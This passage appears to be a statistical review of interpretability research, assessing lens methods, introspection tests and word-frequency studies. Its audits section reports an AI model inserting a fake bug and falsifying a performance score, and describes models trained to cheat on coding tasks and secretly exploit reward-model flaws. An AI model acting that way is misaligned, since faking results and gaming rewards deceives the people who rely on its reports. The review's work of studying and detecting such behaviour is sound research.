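The researchers also compared the score with flags from a natural language autoencoder, which had marked 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853, but it would be a poor alarm because flagged positions are so rare. If scores in both groups followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that let through 10% of the unflagged positions, or about 9,400, would catch only about 115 of the 198 flagged ones. The flags also don't prove awareness, because the autoencoder's descriptions contain many invented details.

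### The Assistant's reactions after post-training

Post-training turns a model that continues any text into one that answers as an assistant. Anthropic's researchers claim that it also gives the model's internal representations the Assistant's point of view. For example, when a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's readouts included "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user's message had ended. When the dose was 1,000 mg, they included "safe". Before post-training, the readouts included words such as "pain" for both doses.

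The researchers tested this on three small sets of prompts.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Words counted as a reaction | Sign test if every prompt agrees | Sign test with one exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user mentions a bereavement | 9 | "sorry", "loss", "grief", "sympathy" | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| The user describes a hazard without noticing it | 10 | "danger", "unsafe", "warning", "toxic" | 0.002 | 0.02 |
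| The user asks the model to choose something but not reveal it yet | 7 | The model's eventual answer | 0.016 | 0.13 |

These sets are small, as the last two columns show. The paper plots the result for each prompt but gives no p-values, and describes the pattern as typical rather than universal. Comparing both models on the same prompts is a strong design, because differences in wording and length cancel out. Three kinds of reaction also agree, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

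The set with hidden answers is best protected against selective choice of words, because the model's own answer determines which word counts. For the other two sets, the paper does not say whether the researchers chose the words before seeing any readouts. The researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke these reactions, and compared only one base model with its post-trained version. The evidence supports earlier reactions of these three kinds in that model. A claim about "the Assistant's point of view" is much broader, and would need to be tested with reactions and prompts chosen by someone who had not seen the results.

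A related experiment has far stronger statistics, but its interpretation is less well supported. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while not thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept still appeared in the readouts nearly every time. The word "damn" also appeared for 82% of the 40 concepts, compared with 30% in the base model, but it never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

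About 33 concepts gave different results in the two conditions, all in the same direction, so an exact McNemar test (a sign test on those concepts) gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 tokens, so it does not matter that the researchers may have noticed "damn" by reading through the readouts.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the model detects its own failure to suppress the concept, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that this failure causes the words about failure to appear. The instruction not to think about something could itself prompt those words. Cases where the model succeeded in suppressing the concept would help to separate these explanations, but there were hardly any. The difference between the instructions holds for this task, but the claim about self-monitoring cannot be judged from these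 results.

### Audits and hidden objectives

The most striking examples come from audits of Claude Opus 4.6. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan, and "fake" before the model wrote any word about deception. In another transcript, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model was falsifying a performance score.

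A transcript of 1,000 tokens, read at 25 layers with ten words each, gives 250,000 entries in which to find examples like these. The paper does not report how often "panic" appears at other commas, or in transcripts where nothing goes wrong. The researchers also have not measured what share of readouts make no sense. The examples are good leads for an investigator, but without these figures readers cannot judge how well they support the claim that the lens reliably reveals a model's intentions.

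The researchers ran more systematic tests on two models that others had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in its readouts and nearly absent from those of a normal model. The other had learned to exploit flaws in the reward models that score responses during training, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on unrelated prompts, but never in those of its control model.

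Both differences are large and have an appropriate control. However, the sample size for the claim that the lens can screen models for hidden objectives is the number of models, which is two. The researchers also knew each model's hidden objective when they counted the words. A fairer test would give an auditor readouts from many models, some without hidden objectives, and not reveal which are which.

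### Jacobian against logit lens on Minerva

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, September 2026) compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. Davide and Collovà stated a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways, which gave 125 prompts. The model accepted the falsehood in 29 cases. They called a truth "suppressed" if it was missing from the answer but its token was among the top ten in a range of later layers.

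| | Logit lens finds the truth | Logit lens does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens finds the truth | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Jacobian lens does not | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 29 |

Only the four prompts on which the lenses disagree can show which is better. If neither were better, all four would favour the same lens with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Davide and Collovà report the p-value of 0.125 and write that the test does not establish an advantage, but one of their paper's figure captions describes the result as "absolute dominance".

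The result also depends on the cutoff. In the four disputed cases, the true token ranked eighth or ninth with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. If the researchers had counted the top 25 tokens, the logit lens would have found all four too. The Jacobian lens also found more suppressed truths in the three other ranges of layers, but those comparisons use the same 29 errors, so they don't independently confirm the result.

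Removing the direction for the false answer worked about equally well with either lens. By an automatic check, the true answer returned in 13 of 25 cases with the Jacobian lens and 12 with the logit lens, so the Jacobian lens has no established advantage on Minerva. This does not overturn Anthropic's own comparison, in which the Jacobian lens detected more unspoken steps than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts. The margin was modest on two of those sets, and a study with 29 usable cases could easily miss a difference of that size.

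Other results in the paper have better support. Removing the direction for the false answer corrected 11 of 25 answers, as judged by two human annotators who did not know which intervention had produced each answer. Removing a random direction corrected none (exact p = 0.001). Removing the false-answer direction also made three answers worse. Since 18 of the 25 prompts stated the falsehood in the same way, the finding applies mainly to prompts of that kind.

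A prompt can presuppose a falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model let the error pass for 18 of 25 facts with such prompts, compared with one to four when the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth. Each of the four comparisons has a p-value of 0.0013 or less, so all survive a Bonferroni correction. The difference between the two kinds of prompt therefore holds up. But the presupposing prompts ask about something else, while the others ask directly about the disputed fact, so the data do not show how much of the difference comes from presupposing the falsehood and how much from changing the question.

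Davide and Collovà also tested whether the readouts lean more towards caution on risky requests than on matched safe ones, using 124 pairs in 12 categories of risk. Four categories had p-values below 0.05. Two of them, sycophancy and disclosing confidential information, remained significant after Holm's correction and also under Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. The claim holds for those two categories but not for risk in general. Most categories had only ten pairs, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other categories. Even in the two that passed, the readouts may reflect the words that make a request risky rather than a judgement about the risk.

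### "The keys" in GPT-2

A May 2026 study shows how a confound can survive a strict correction. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures from its successes on a simple task. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts.

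In one study, researchers tested all 24,576 features at one layer, and 146 remained significant after Holm's correction. The feature with the largest difference was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its label in the Neuronpedia database concerns cryptographic keys, which have no obvious connection to the task.

The explanation was in the prompts. In 45 of them, the object changing hands was "the keys".

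| | Prompts | Failures | Features that pass Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 300 | 61 (20%) | 146 |
| Without "the keys" | 255 | 19 (7%) | 5 |

The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys". Any feature that responds to the word "keys" will therefore appear to predict failure, whether or not it is related to the task.

The confound may not explain all of the drop from 146 to 5. Removing the prompts also removed more than two-thirds of the failures, which reduces power. If activations vary equally among failures and successes, the same standardized difference now gives a t-statistic about 40% smaller. Some of the 141 lost features might pass again with more failures on prompts without "the keys". Until someone collects these, the claim that 146 features track failure in general does not hold up, and the five remaining features are candidates for further testing.

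Moghadasi and Ghaderi also checked whether the top feature causes the failures. If it did, removing its contribution from the activations should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy went from 3 of 45 to 2 of 45. They also generated new sets of 300 prompts with different random seeds. Across five seeds, including the original, the feature ranked first only once. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one using the top 100 features, with an AUC of 0.93 for both. The claim that this feature alone causes the failures does not hold up, but several features acting together, or an earlier layer, could still be responsible.

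The finding that the model fails more often on prompts with "the keys" holds up. In all five sets, it failed on between 75% and 93% of these prompts, while none of the other seven objects had a failure rate above about 16%. The reason is still unclear. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest leaving out objects whose names have another common meaning, but they base this advice on a single word. "The ball" also has two meanings, and it was among the seven objects with low failure rates.

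### Introspection in Claude and Llama

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models can report on their own internal states. Researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a model while it was processing a prompt, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That figure is for the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it is probably a little higher than the same settings would produce on new concepts.

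An attempted replication on Llama 3.1 405B used only two concepts, which is enough to show that an effect is possible in Llama but too few to show that Llama differs from Claude. If the true success rate were 20% and each concept had one trial, both trials would fail 64% of the time. The 95% Wilson interval would be 0% to 66% after two failures and 34% to 100% after two successes. More trials per concept would not help, since the sample would still be two concepts.

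The Jacobian lens paper has a larger test on Sonnet 4.5, with 100 concepts. The researchers injected the lens direction for a concept, such as "lightning", while the model was reading the user's message, and the model named the right concept in most trials. However, the researchers had written the start of the model's reply, which claimed that it had detected a thought. The test therefore measures whether the model can name an injected concept, but not whether it can tell that something was injected.

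Two results count against the explanation that the model names an injected concept simply because the lens direction makes it more likely to say the word. In the paper's example, the injected model said "lightning" only when it had to name the thought, not earlier in its reply. And when the researchers injected the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the lens directions, even several times more strongly, the model rarely named the concept.

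The evidence that Sonnet 4.5 can use an injected concept to answer a question about its thoughts holds. The broader claim of introspection holds in a weaker form, since detection in the original experiments was unreliable. Two concepts are too few to judge the question for Llama.

### Words over-used by ChatGPT

Some claims about word frequency hold up easily. For example, many readers noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use words such as "delve" unusually often. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 15 million PubMed abstracts. They predicted each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency before ChatGPT's release. The word "delves" appeared in more than 25 times as many abstracts as predicted.

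The study counts abstracts that contain a word, not occurrences of the word. The ratio for "delves" is also far too large to be due to chance, even in a search through tens of thousands of words.

The same calculation for earlier years provides a control. The pandemic also produced a surge of new vocabulary, but mostly words specific to the topic, such as drug names. The 2024 surge was mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in an abstract on any subject, so a new research topic is an unlikely cause.

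The claim that these words spread abruptly after ChatGPT's release holds up, and language models are by far the most plausible cause. However, the study measures published abstracts, not ChatGPT's unedited output. Some researchers may have picked up the words from reading other people's abstracts, and editing changes what a model produces. Comparing a model's own abstracts with human ones for the same papers would directly test whether the model uses these words more than people do.

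### From single cases to the field

These cases are not a random sample of research on language models, so the share that holds up is weak evidence about the field as a whole. A broader 2026 project coded 186 claims from interpretability papers. Coding can compare a paper's claims with its evidence, but only a new experiment can show whether the result recurs.

If the 186 claims were a random sample and researchers retested them all, the replication rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Claims from the same paper share prompts, models and tools, so the real margin would be wider. With three claims per paper and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 186 claims would be equivalent to 93 independent ones, giving a margin of about 10 points. Researchers would also have to choose one analysis for each retest, and in Mahale's study of circuits in GPT-2, defensible analyses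 of the same behaviour gave conflicting results most of the time.
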